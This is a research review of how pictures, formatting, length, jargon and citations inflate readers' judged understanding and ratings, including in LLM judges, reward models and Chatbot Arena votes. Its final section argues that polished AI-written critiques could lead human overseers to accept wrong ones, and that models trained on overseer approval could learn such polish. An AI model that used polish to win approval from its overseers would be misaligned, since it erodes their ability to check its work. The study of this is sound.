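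For longer material, Dunlosky and colleagues favor the belief account. In their two experiments combined, the 3D lecture video raised predictions by *d* = 0.36 over the 2D video but did not reliably raise scores. To find out what students believe, they showed both videos to another 49 students and asked which format they learn more from, on a scale from 1 (much more from 2D) to 7 (much more from 3D), with 4 meaning no difference. The average answer was 4.8 for themselves and 5.0 for people in general, and about 30% preferred 2D for their own learning.

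The survey shows that many students think 3D is better, though not by much, but different students made the predictions, so it can't show that this belief raised them. The surveyed students also answered just after watching both videos, so their opinion may have come from how easy each one was to follow. An experiment could avoid this problem by asking for predictions before the video starts, as Mueller and colleagues did with type size.

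Serra and Dunlosky's lightning photographs, which raised judgments as much as diagrams did, also fit both the ease-of-processing and belief accounts. A photo of a lightning bolt brings lightning to mind, and it also looks like something from a good textbook. The study's design seems to favor belief, because each student saw either photographs or plain text and the photographs still raised judgments, whereas photos in the trivia experiments had no effect when people had nothing to compare them with. But Dunlosky and colleagues weaken this argument by pointing out that beliefs also influence judgments less when each person sees only one version.

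Asking readers doesn't settle whether ease of processing or belief in pictures is the cause. Hardly any of the students in Jaeger and Fiorella's research said they had used pictures to predict their test scores. That would be surprising if they were consciously applying a rule about pictures, but less so if the pictures had changed how the text felt to read, or if the students had applied the rule without noticing.

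Researchers could compare the two explanations directly by giving separate groups the lightning text with no pictures, with photographs of lightning, or with equally attractive photographs of something irrelevant, such as chairs. All the readers would predict their scores and take the same test. If the photographs of chairs lowered predictions but not scores, the result would be hard to explain by a belief that pictures help. If scores fell as well, readers might have noticed that the photographs were distracting them. In a second version, researchers could tell some readers in advance that photographs do not help people understand this text. If belief in pictures is the cause, these readers' predictions should fall to the level of the plain-text group, provided that they accept what they are told and apply it.

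A clear result for photographs might not hold for every kind of picture. Ikeda and colleagues' readers gave higher ratings with brain images than with bar graphs, possibly because brain images are easier to connect with the topic or because they look more scientific. Cardwell and colleagues also caution that people often stop relying on ease when they have something more relevant to judge by, such as the details of a passage. Ease may therefore matter most when someone glances at a page and decides whether they already know the subject, and less after they have worked through the explanation. Both ease and belief seem to play a part at least for type size, but experiments have not yet shown which matters more for pictures that accompany a text.

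## Meta-analyses and failed replications

Many of the experiments on pictures and judged understanding had fewer than 200 participants, and their results often disagree. Researchers can estimate an effect better by pooling studies in a meta-analysis or by repeating a study with more people. They have done a meta-analysis on pictures in test questions, and replications on whether a picture of a brain makes an article more credible. Both topics differ slightly from whether pictures make readers think they understand a text.

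### Pictures in test questions

*Multimedia effects in testing* (Schewior and Lindner, 2026) pooled 158 results from 42 studies of tests and problem solving. It sorted pictures by what each contributes to the question. Suppose a question asks how far up a wall a 5-meter ladder reaches if its foot is 3 meters from the wall. A photograph of a hardware store would be *decorative*. A drawing of the ladder and the wall, labeled with the two lengths, would be *representational*, because it shows what the question already describes. If the lengths appeared only in the drawing, it would be *informative*, and nobody could answer the question without it.

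The table gives the average effects (*g*) compared with text alone. Positive numbers mean that the outcome was higher with the picture.

| Outcome | Decorative pictures | Representational pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.02 (*p* = .669) | 0.35 (*p* < .001) |
| Metacognition | 0.22 (*p* = .382) | 0.32 (*p* < .001) |
| Time on task | −0.10 (*p* = .118) | −0.01 (*p* = .938) |
| Feelings and motivation | 0.03 (*p* = .302) | 0.21 (*p* < .001) |

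The effects of informative pictures varied widely from study to study.

"Metacognition" is a loose label here. An earlier review of the same field, *Revisiting Picture Functions in Multimedia Testing* (Schewior and Lindner, 2024), used it for how sure people were that their answers were correct and how easy or difficult a question seemed. Under the same heading, the review discussed a study in which students agreed more often with true-or-false statements that had a picture, and another in which students made fewer conceptual errors, which is hardly a judgment. The 0.32 for representational pictures therefore probably means that people felt more confident or found the questions easier, not that they got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

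It doesn't mean that they overestimated themselves either, because their scores also rose. The two effects look almost equal, but each is in standard deviations of its own measure, so one can't be subtracted from the other. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the pictures raised them by 7 points. Confidence would have risen by about 5 points if its standard deviation was 15 points, and by almost 10 if it was 30. Overestimation would have fallen in the first case and risen in the second.

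Decorative pictures are more worrying because any confidence they add comes with no improvement in scores. If they had no effect on metacognition, chance alone would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed 0.22 about 38% of the time (*p* = .382). This doesn't establish that they have no effect, because the estimate and *p* value imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.27 to 0.71, or a wider one if the calculation allowed for a small number of studies. Decorative pictures could lower people's confidence slightly, leave it unchanged, or raise it more than representational pictures do. The 0.27 that Cardwell and colleagues found for the effect of photos on perceived knowledge is also well within this range.

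The same calculation for performance gives an interval from about −0.11 to 0.07. This result is also "not significant", but it is much more informative because the interval excludes all but very small effects on scores.

The difference in precision probably reflects how few researchers have asked test-takers for judgments. In a 2024 review of research up to December 2022, Schewior and Lindner found twelve studies that compared performance with and without decorative pictures. None found a significant effect. Only four measured metacognition. Three of those found no effect, including Lindner's experiment with 404 students in *Representational and decorative pictures in science and mathematics tests* (2020). In the fourth, students were more confident in their answers when there was a picture.

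Even a precise estimate might not apply to someone reading a textbook. A test-taker can look at the picture while working out the answer, whereas a reader sees it while learning and has to judge how well a later test will go. Test-takers who rate their certainty have also already tried to answer, which may keep a picture from inflating their confidence, as Scherer et al. suggested about their experiments.

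People taking a test also have a reason to ignore anything that doesn't help them. In the eye-tracking studies in the 2024 review, test-takers looked at decorative pictures rarely and briefly. Someone reading about lightning has less reason to skip a spectacular photograph, and may not know until the test that it was useless.

### Brain images and credibility

The history of research on brain images shows the risk of trusting the first estimate of an effect. This research concerns *judged credibility*, or how sound or believable readers find a text, rather than how well they think they have understood it.

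McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 undergraduates three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies. Each article contained a mistake in reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves math skills because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Every student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same results and one with no picture. The students rated how much they agreed that the scientific reasoning made sense, on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave the highest ratings to the articles with brain images.

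(The students also rated how well written the articles were. Brain images and bar graphs both raised this rating, from 2.77 to 2.92 and 2.90, although the pictures had nothing to do with the writing.)

In a second experiment, 128 students rated the reasoning more highly with a brain image than with an equally colorful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. This result is weaker than the first because its *t* statistic of 1.85 is significant only in a one-sided test, which does not allow for the possibility that the map did better.

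The third experiment used a real BBC article, *Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals*. This time each of the 108 students saw only one version, with or without a brain image. Half of each group also got a passage in which a researcher criticized the article's conclusion. Students who saw the image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The effect was 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 and 0.20 in the first two experiments.

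Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had hoped to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the third experiment ten times with a total of 1,971 people, including high school students, undergraduates, online workers and members of the public. Five of the repetitions used the article without the criticism and five with it.

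When the new results were pooled with the original ones, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original results alone. Only one of the ten new experiments found a significant effect, and it had 68 participants. The effect did not seem to depend on people's age or education, and chance could explain the differences between the experiments.

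The original result could have occurred without any mistake. Ratings in the replications mostly had a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, so 0.07 points is about 0.11 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small 80% of the time would take well over 1,000 people in each group, and McCabe and Castel had about 54. With groups of that size, a difference has to reach about 0.38 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect was 0.11, their experiment had about a 9% chance of a significant result, and any significant result in the right direction would be more than three times the true effect. Theirs was 0.40. The same reasoning applies to small experiments on judged understanding whose results nobody has repeated.

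To check whether people had become more skeptical about neuroscience in the meantime, Michael and colleagues repeated another well-known study, in which Weisberg and colleagues had added irrelevant neuroscience to the *wording* of explanations. One explanation concerned the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation merely restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The neuroscience version added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

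The effect of irrelevant neuroscience held up in five new experiments with 797 people. Across these and the original experiment, it raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% CI 0.23 to 0.57). Neuroscience still persuaded people, so general skepticism can't explain why the image did so little.

The image may have had little to add because the BBC article was already full of neuroscience. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* reports that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this directly in 2015. People rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience more highly than explanations without any, but adding a brain image to the neuroscience had no further effect. The test doesn't show whether a brain image would persuade people when the text doesn't mention the brain.

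Michael and colleagues suggest another reason, related to the fluency account. A photo of a rainbow helps people think about rainbows because they know what rainbows are. Someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes do may get no more help from a scan of them than from an ink blot. Two of the replication researchers, Newman and Garry, had also worked on the experiments in which photos made trivia claims more believable, so they had reason to expect an effect.

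In *Look Again*, Hook and Farah (2013) ran three experiments with a total of 988 people. Each person saw brain scans, photographs or (in two of the experiments) bar charts with every article. Brain scans made the research seem more interesting than the other pictures did in the first experiment, which had 180 people, but not in the two larger ones. They did not make the research seem more credible in any of the three. In the largest experiment, with 614 people, average agreement with the articles' conclusions on a five-point scale was 3.72 with brain scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with bar charts.

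Everyone in these experiments read the articles with a picture, so the experiments couldn't detect an increase in credibility that was equal for all three kinds of picture. Hook and Farah's result is good evidence against a special effect of brain scans, but it doesn't count against a general preference for text with pictures. The ten replications by Michael and colleagues provide evidence about that preference because they compared a picture with no picture, though only for one article and one kind of image.

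*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants. Neuroscience information had a mild but highly statistically significant effect on how laypeople evaluated what they read. With that many participants, even a small effect can be highly significant, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance.

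### Seeing one version or both

Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, also found no effect of brain images in four experiments, including direct replications of the original studies. The effect appeared in a fifth experiment, where people could compare brain images with other ways of showing the same kind of data. According to KNKX's *'Brain Porn' Not So Seductive After All?* (2013), people rated the second of two summaries more highly if it was the only one with a 3D brain image.

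Psychologists call an experiment *within-person* if each participant sees both versions, and *between-person* if each sees only one. A within-person experiment is more likely to find an effect, partly because comparing each person's ratings with each other removes the noise caused by some people giving high ratings to everything.

Suppose a picture raises ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation, and a researcher has 100 participants. If half rate an article with a picture and half rate one without, the experiment will detect the effect about one time in four. If all 100 rate both kinds of article, and each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, the experiment will detect the same effect about seven times in ten.

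The second reason is psychological, because seeing more than one version can change the influence itself. A person who sees a plain article after an illustrated one may notice that something is missing, or that it is harder to imagine what the text describes. They may also guess what the researchers are interested in and respond accordingly. Michael and colleagues mention the first possibility in discussing an experiment by Keehner and colleagues, in which each person saw five kinds of brain image and some images made an article more credible than others did. They suggest that seeing the whole series encouraged people to rely on how easy each image was to process.

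The published effect sizes don't show a simple pattern. McCabe and Castel's largest effect came from their only between-person experiment, although the replications suggest that chance inflated it. Effect sizes from between-person and within-person experiments can also be hard to compare, because some researchers divide a within-person difference by how much ratings vary between people, and others by how much the difference itself varies. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.8, the second method makes the same effect look about 1.6 times as large.

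Väth and colleagues used both designs to study irrelevant neuroscience in the wording, and got different results:

- In a classroom experiment that ran for years, each of 887 biology and biochemistry students rated one explanation from −2 to 2. Irrelevant neuroscience *lowered* the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it).
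- In an online experiment, 430 people rated up to four explanations each, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. It raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

This looks like the difference we would expect if comparison matters, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The classroom experiment used four versions of a single explanation and took place during a course on good scientific practice. The online experiment covered 18 phenomena, and its participants varied widely in education.

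Better evidence comes from Schweitzer and colleagues' experiments and from those on trivia claims, in which related photos made claims more believable only if some of the claims had no photo. *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias* (Baker, Ware and colleagues, 2017) likewise describes a field that first found an effect, then repeatedly failed to find it, and finally found it again under certain circumstances. So pictures probably do influence credibility more when readers can compare material with and without them. Which design is more realistic depends on the reader. Most people read one version of a news article, but someone choosing between two textbooks sees both.

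Being able to compare illustrated and plain versions seems to matter less for how well students think they understand a text. The lightning photographs and the diagrams in the larger chemistry study raised students' judgments even though each student saw only one version. The geoscience illustrations made little difference, even to students who could compare them with plain excerpts. These experiments used different pictures and texts, so they can't show how much comparison would change the effect of any one picture.

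Ikeda and colleagues found that brain images made readers rate their own comprehension of a text more highly. The failed replications don't directly challenge this finding, because Michael, Hook and their colleagues asked people what they thought of the article, not how well they had understood it. But Ikeda and colleagues' readers also found the text more credible with brain images than with bar graphs, and Hook and Farah found no such difference with many more people. This is a reason to repeat the comprehension study with as many people as Hook and Farah had before relying on its result.

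## Formatting and length in ratings of answers and reviews

Readers' judgments of a text's quality can differ from their judgments of how well they understood it. A student may admire an explanation but feel they haven't understood it, or find a review easy to follow but worthless. Pictures can also raise judgments of quality, as they did among McCabe and Castel's students. AI-written answers often have no pictures, but many have headings, bullet points and bold type. *Format bias* is a preference for a text because of such formatting when its content is no better. Preferring longer texts when the extra words add nothing is a separate bias.

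Researchers study both biases by asking people or language models to rate texts or choose between them. The ratings don't measure whether the raters felt they had understood the texts. To check whether the raters were right, the researchers need to know which text is better.

### Padded peer reviews

The experiment closest to rating critiques comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers criticize one another's papers before publication. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of ten papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and wrote a longer version of each without adding new assessments. They turned section headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as text. The average length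 rose from 268 to 755 words. In one review, they replaced the opening words of a criticism, "Training efficiency", with a sentence saying that the second con, in the reviewer's opinion, concerned training efficiency.

All 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their reviewing as meta-reviewers. Each received one of the ten papers with either the short or the long version of its review, chosen at random, and rated the review's quality from 1 (very low) to 7 (exceptional). Nobody told them that the experiment was about length. The short reviews averaged 3.73 and the long ones 4.29.

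Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect with a statistic called tau, the probability that a randomly chosen rating of a review's long version is higher than a randomly chosen rating of its short version, counting ties as half. If length made no difference, tau would be 0.5. Suppose two people give the short version 3 and 4, and two others give the long version 4 and 5. The long version's rating is higher in three of the four pairs and equal in one, so tau is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

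| Rating | Evaluators | Tau | Increase in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | All 458 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 334 reviewers | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 124 meta-reviewers | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Covers everything it should (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
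| Shows understanding of the paper (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

All of these increases were statistically significant. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tau of 0.64 would correspond to Cohen's *d* of about 0.5, which is larger than most of the effects of pictures on judged understanding. The effect on meta-reviewers was somewhat smaller, but the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. (The last row concerns the reviewer's understanding of the paper. Nobody asked the evaluators how well they themselves had understood the review.)

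The large increase for coverage may be partly reasonable. Evaluators using the rating form had to check whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padding put the reviewer's ratings of such things into sentences. An evaluator could fairly conclude that the longer review covered more. The higher ratings for support and constructiveness are harder to defend, because the padding added no evidence or suggestions.

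Length can also be a sensible cue. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which published papers that had received longer reviews later got more citations. A person who writes a long review has usually spent more time on it, so an evaluator in a hurry might reasonably take length as a sign of effort. Length is a much weaker sign if a language model wrote the review, because adding 500 words takes a model almost no time.

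The evaluators had volunteered and knew that their ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than a meta-reviewer deciding whether to accept a paper. The experiment also didn't test whether padding changes such decisions. Ratings of reviews do partly reflect quality. In an older experiment that Goldberg and colleagues describe, researchers sent reviewers an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of them. But the ratings are noisy. In the main NeurIPS data, excluding ties, two evaluators who rated the same pair of reviews disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings.

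The recommendation in a review can affect how authors rate it more than its length does. Authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even when the two reviews were similar in length and others had rated them about equally good.

### Language models as judges of layout

Developers often use language models as judges to compare other models' answers, because human raters are slow and expensive. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether five of these judges favored Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type in plain text. A language model answered 50 questions, writing each answer once in Markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Each judge compared every pair twice, in opposite orders, and could choose either version or call a tie.

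The *style score* is the share of a judge's choices that went to the Markdown version minus the share that went to plain prose. A judge that always chose Markdown would score +1, and one that chose each version equally often would score 0.

| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
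| Math and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges clearly favored Markdown overall. They favored it most for technical answers and least for creative writing, though each score for a single type of question rests on only 20 comparisons. As Soumik acknowledges, the judges may have been rewarding readability. Numbered steps can make a solution easier to follow, but bullet points rarely improve a story.

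To check this, two people looked at 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so they had little reason to prefer either version.

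The choices came from only two readers, one of them Soumik, so they are thin evidence about people in general. One reader chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other half the time. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points, but calculates it as if the 60 choices were independent, when they reflect the tastes of two people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a later test of language models as judges, cites earlier research in which rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models.

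Soumik also measured the judges' preference for length, using answers that a model had expanded from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. On the same scale from −1 to +1, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini Pro +0.40 and Gemini Flash +0.24 in favor of the longer answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude, despite its strong format bias, slightly favored the shorter answers at −0.12. When the shorter answer was a full answer cut off partway, all five judges chose the full one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognize useful length.

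Making the judge reason step by step before choosing was the most consistent way to reduce format bias. It lowered Gemini Pro's style score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. But it also shifted some judges toward longer answers. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

A second method combined step-by-step reasoning with a list of criteria and showed each pair in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human choices from 58% to 69.5% on a general set of 400 comparisons, but it didn't reduce Claude's bias toward Markdown, as its style score rose slightly to 0.73.

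A judge with a high style score can still usually pick the better answer. Both versions in Soumik's style pairs were equally good, so a judge that preferred Markdown was not choosing a worse answer. Soumik also used 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and the other was superficially attractive. Without any correction, the judges chose correctly 67% to 84% of the time. Having them reason before choosing raised Claude's figure from 74% to 87% and changed the others by 4 points or less.

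Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced them, so these scores may not apply to the judges developers use now. More recently, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judge models and also found that they differ, with a bias toward longer answers in all but one, Skywork. Anyone relying on a judge would need to test that particular model.

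### Length and Markdown in human votes

The largest collections of human preferences come from websites where people vote. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more Markdown formatting, and the association was stronger for length.

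Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train *reward models*, which score answers to predict which ones people will prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, which can pick up the reward model's biases. Early in training, the reward models relied on length and Markdown more than the voters did. They predicted the vote correctly for 82% of pairs when people had preferred the longer answer, but for only 57% when people had preferred the shorter one. A model that judged by length alone would have scored 100% and 0%. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. Larger reward models also relied less on style.

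These are correlations, and longer answers on Stack Exchange often contain more information. Soumik's pairs kept the content roughly constant, so extra length added no facts. This difference may explain why length matters more than Markdown in human votes, while most of Soumik's judges responded more strongly to Markdown.

Length and formatting also affect public rankings of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which runs the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed when LMSYS adjusted for length and Markdown.

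The adjustment, called *style control*, uses a logistic model. The probability that model A's answer beats model B's is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where

*x* = (quality of A − quality of B) + *w* × (difference in style).

Each model has one quality value for all its answers, but the style difference varies from vote to vote. For length, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A computer finds the quality values and the weight *w* that best fit all the votes. It can estimate *w* because the same model writes longer answers to some questions than to others, so the model's results with relatively long answers can be compared with its results with relatively short ones.

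Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B are equally good but A's answers are always twice as long. If A writes 400 words and B writes 200, the style difference is 200/600, or one third. If *w* is 1, then *x* is also one third, and A wins 58% of the votes. Without style control, A would rank above B, but controlling for style would attribute A's extra wins to length and rank the two models as equal.

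The real calculation has a separate weight for each feature, such as length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Arena, as the site is now called, reports that length has by far the largest weight. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds.

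Style control cannot separate useful style from useless style. If A's answers are longer because they include worked examples, and voters like the examples, the model will attribute at least part of that benefit to length. The same applies to headings that help people find what they need. A style-controlled ranking estimates how often A would beat B if their answers matched in length and layout, so it may underrate A's clear writing. It can also overrate answers for qualities it doesn't measure, such as an authoritative tone. Because each style feature has the same weight for every question, the adjustment may be too small for math answers and too large for stories. Finding out whether voters favor layout for its own sake requires an experiment that changes only the layout.

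Wang and colleagues' results suggest that careful rating reduces the influence of style. They tested their reward models on labels from trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines, votes from Chatbot Arena, and labels from GPT-4. Style control made little difference to how well the models predicted the trained annotators' choices, but it made a considerable difference on the other two sets. The three sets also contained different answers, so the guidelines may not be the only reason.

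### Where reward models and people part ways

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that provides evidence votes can't. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites, so accidental effects of rewriting were less likely to distort the comparison. Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

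| Changed version | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Laid out as a list | 89.5% | About as often |

Reward models favored length and jargon more than people did, but they matched people's strong preference for lists. That preference conflicts with Soumik's check, in which two people were almost indifferent to Markdown. Part of the gap comes from counting majority choices. If each person independently chose the list 80% of the time, a majority of three would choose it 90% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the answers, which may have encouraged them to reward neat layout. They also had hundreds of participants, while Soumik had two, so their result is better evidence that people like lists. It doesn't show that lists helped anyone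 understand or use the answers.

The result for length also seems to contradict the peer-review experiment, where people gave padded texts higher ratings. This may be because Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants saw the two versions side by side and could notice that the longer one said nothing more. Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators saw only one version, so they couldn't easily tell how much of it was padding. If this is right, comparing texts makes people less likely to be swayed by useless length, whereas comparison seems to make them more susceptible to pictures when they judge whether claims are true. But a short answer about exercise is very different from a review of a technical paper, and people may expect a good review to be long.

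The reward models may favor jargon because of their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people had preferred that answer 54% of the time. Answers with technical terms may often come from better-informed writers, so jargon would tend to accompany quality in ordinary data. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon and changed nothing else, people mostly rejected the version with jargon, but the models had apparently learned to reward the jargon itself.

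Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models by training them further on pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. After this training, the models agreed with people more often on jargon. On length, they chose the longer answer less often, but their disagreement with people fell only slightly, well within the range of chance. On lists, where the models had already matched people, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs, also within the range of chance. There is little reason to train a model to avoid lists if its users like them for good reasons.

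More recent work suggests that the problem persists, at least in small reward models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested five of them on Arena votes selected because style favoured the answer people had rejected. The models predicted between 20% and 51% of these votes correctly, with an average of 33%, whereas guessing would give 50%. The models are much more accurate in ordinary use, because the test leaves out all the votes where style and preference agree. But the results show that style often outweighed whatever else the models had learned about what people like.

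Liu and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the whole model. They identified which of its internal patterns went with features such as length or a confident tone, and changed the final step of its calculation so that those patterns counted for less. Average accuracy on the selected votes rose by 18 points, but only to about the level of guessing.

### Clear answers, worse answers and citations

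In most of these experiments, the better-looking text was no worse than the other. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) instead used pairs in which one answer was meant to be better. For each of 30 questions, the better answer drew on relevant documents and covered the topic well. The other covered only one aspect of the topic or was generated by a language model without sources. Participants said which answer they trusted more, first without and then with an explanation of how well each answer was sourced or how much it covered.

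Participants trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, but in 165 with them. Many preferred the worse answer because it seemed clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. One praised an answer for naming practical resources, and others were persuaded by specific examples, whether or not they were accurate.

People didn't necessarily choose the worse answer in the other 216 comparisons, because they could also say that they trusted both equally. An answer from a model's memory can also be just as accurate as one with sources, so a person who trusted it wasn't necessarily wrong. The study had 21 participants, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and Balog learned of clarity's importance from participants' comments, not by varying clarity themselves, and people may not know what swayed them. The study is a reason to test whether clear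 writing can hide poor content, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

The explanations worked partly because they explicitly described the worse answer's faults, such as having no traceable origin. Some participants still dismissed the explanations, saying sources don't matter for a subjective question such as which Marvel film is best.

Citations are a less explicit signal that an answer has support. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations linked to relevant web pages, and for others to pages the system had found for somebody else's question. These random citations resemble decorative pictures because they make an answer look well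 supported without giving the reader any information about it.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The effect was small, since the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, by a calculation from the published statistics. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person supplied ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

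The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the rest, they could not tell a relevant citation from a random one. The lower trust in random citations must therefore have come from the few answers that people checked, or from chance differences between the groups. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much (7.55 on average) as one with no citations (7.73). Checking may have removed the trust that a random citation added, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check.

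## Whether polished AI-written critiques could mislead the people who check AI work

Researchers could test whether polish misleads overseers by collecting AI-written critiques of computer programs, some right and some wrong. One group of overseers would read the critiques as plain text, and another would read the same words with headings, bold type and a diagram. Both groups would rate how well they understood each critique, answer questions about it and then decide whether to accept the program.

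No published experiment appears to have done this. The claim that polished critiques mislead overseers is therefore an inference from other research, and it takes four steps:

1. Polish raises overseers' judgments of how well they understand a critique.
2. Overseers who feel that they understand a critique check it less.
3. More wrong critiques then get past them. (A critique can be wrong because it reports a bug that isn't there or because it misses one that is.)
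4. AI systems that developers train on overseers' approval learn to write more polished critiques.

### Feeling that one understands AI output

Most of the evidence that polish makes readers think they have understood more comes from students reading about science, and it is mixed. Ackerman, Leiser and Shpigelman's study of worked solutions, the closest case to a critique, found that useless illustrations made students more confident that they had understood. There is hardly any evidence on headings, lists and bold type, because most studies measured only preference.

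In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people rated seven visualizations meant to show why a machine-learning model had made a prediction. One was a photo of a circuit board with a yellow patch over the area that had led the model to reject it. In August 2026, participants rated each visualization twice, once without and once with a written explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

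Truss and colleagues did not test understanding, so nobody knows whether the increase was an illusion or the explanations really helped. The explanations made the most difference to people who rarely used such visualizations, as one would expect if the text taught them how to read the colors. The study also added words to pictures, whereas the worry about critiques is that polish adds no information.

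People whose judgments of their own understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust. This fits the idea that feeling one understands AI output makes it more credible, but it is only a correlation. The explanations also gave people another reason for trust, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about the circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%.

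In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people with no training in data analysis as they used ChatGPT to make charts about films or cars. The 178 charts averaged 1.9 design flaws each, such as missing units or a truncated axis, and 42 were difficult or impossible to use. Eight participants seemed to trust ChatGPT partly because the charts looked clear, even when the charts had flaws they hadn't noticed. Across 60 sessions, participants tried to verify the data only three times.

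A clear chart can hide an important choice about how its data were calculated. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and revenues that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. Someone who saw only one chart could follow it easily and still draw a conclusion that depended on a calculation they didn't know about.

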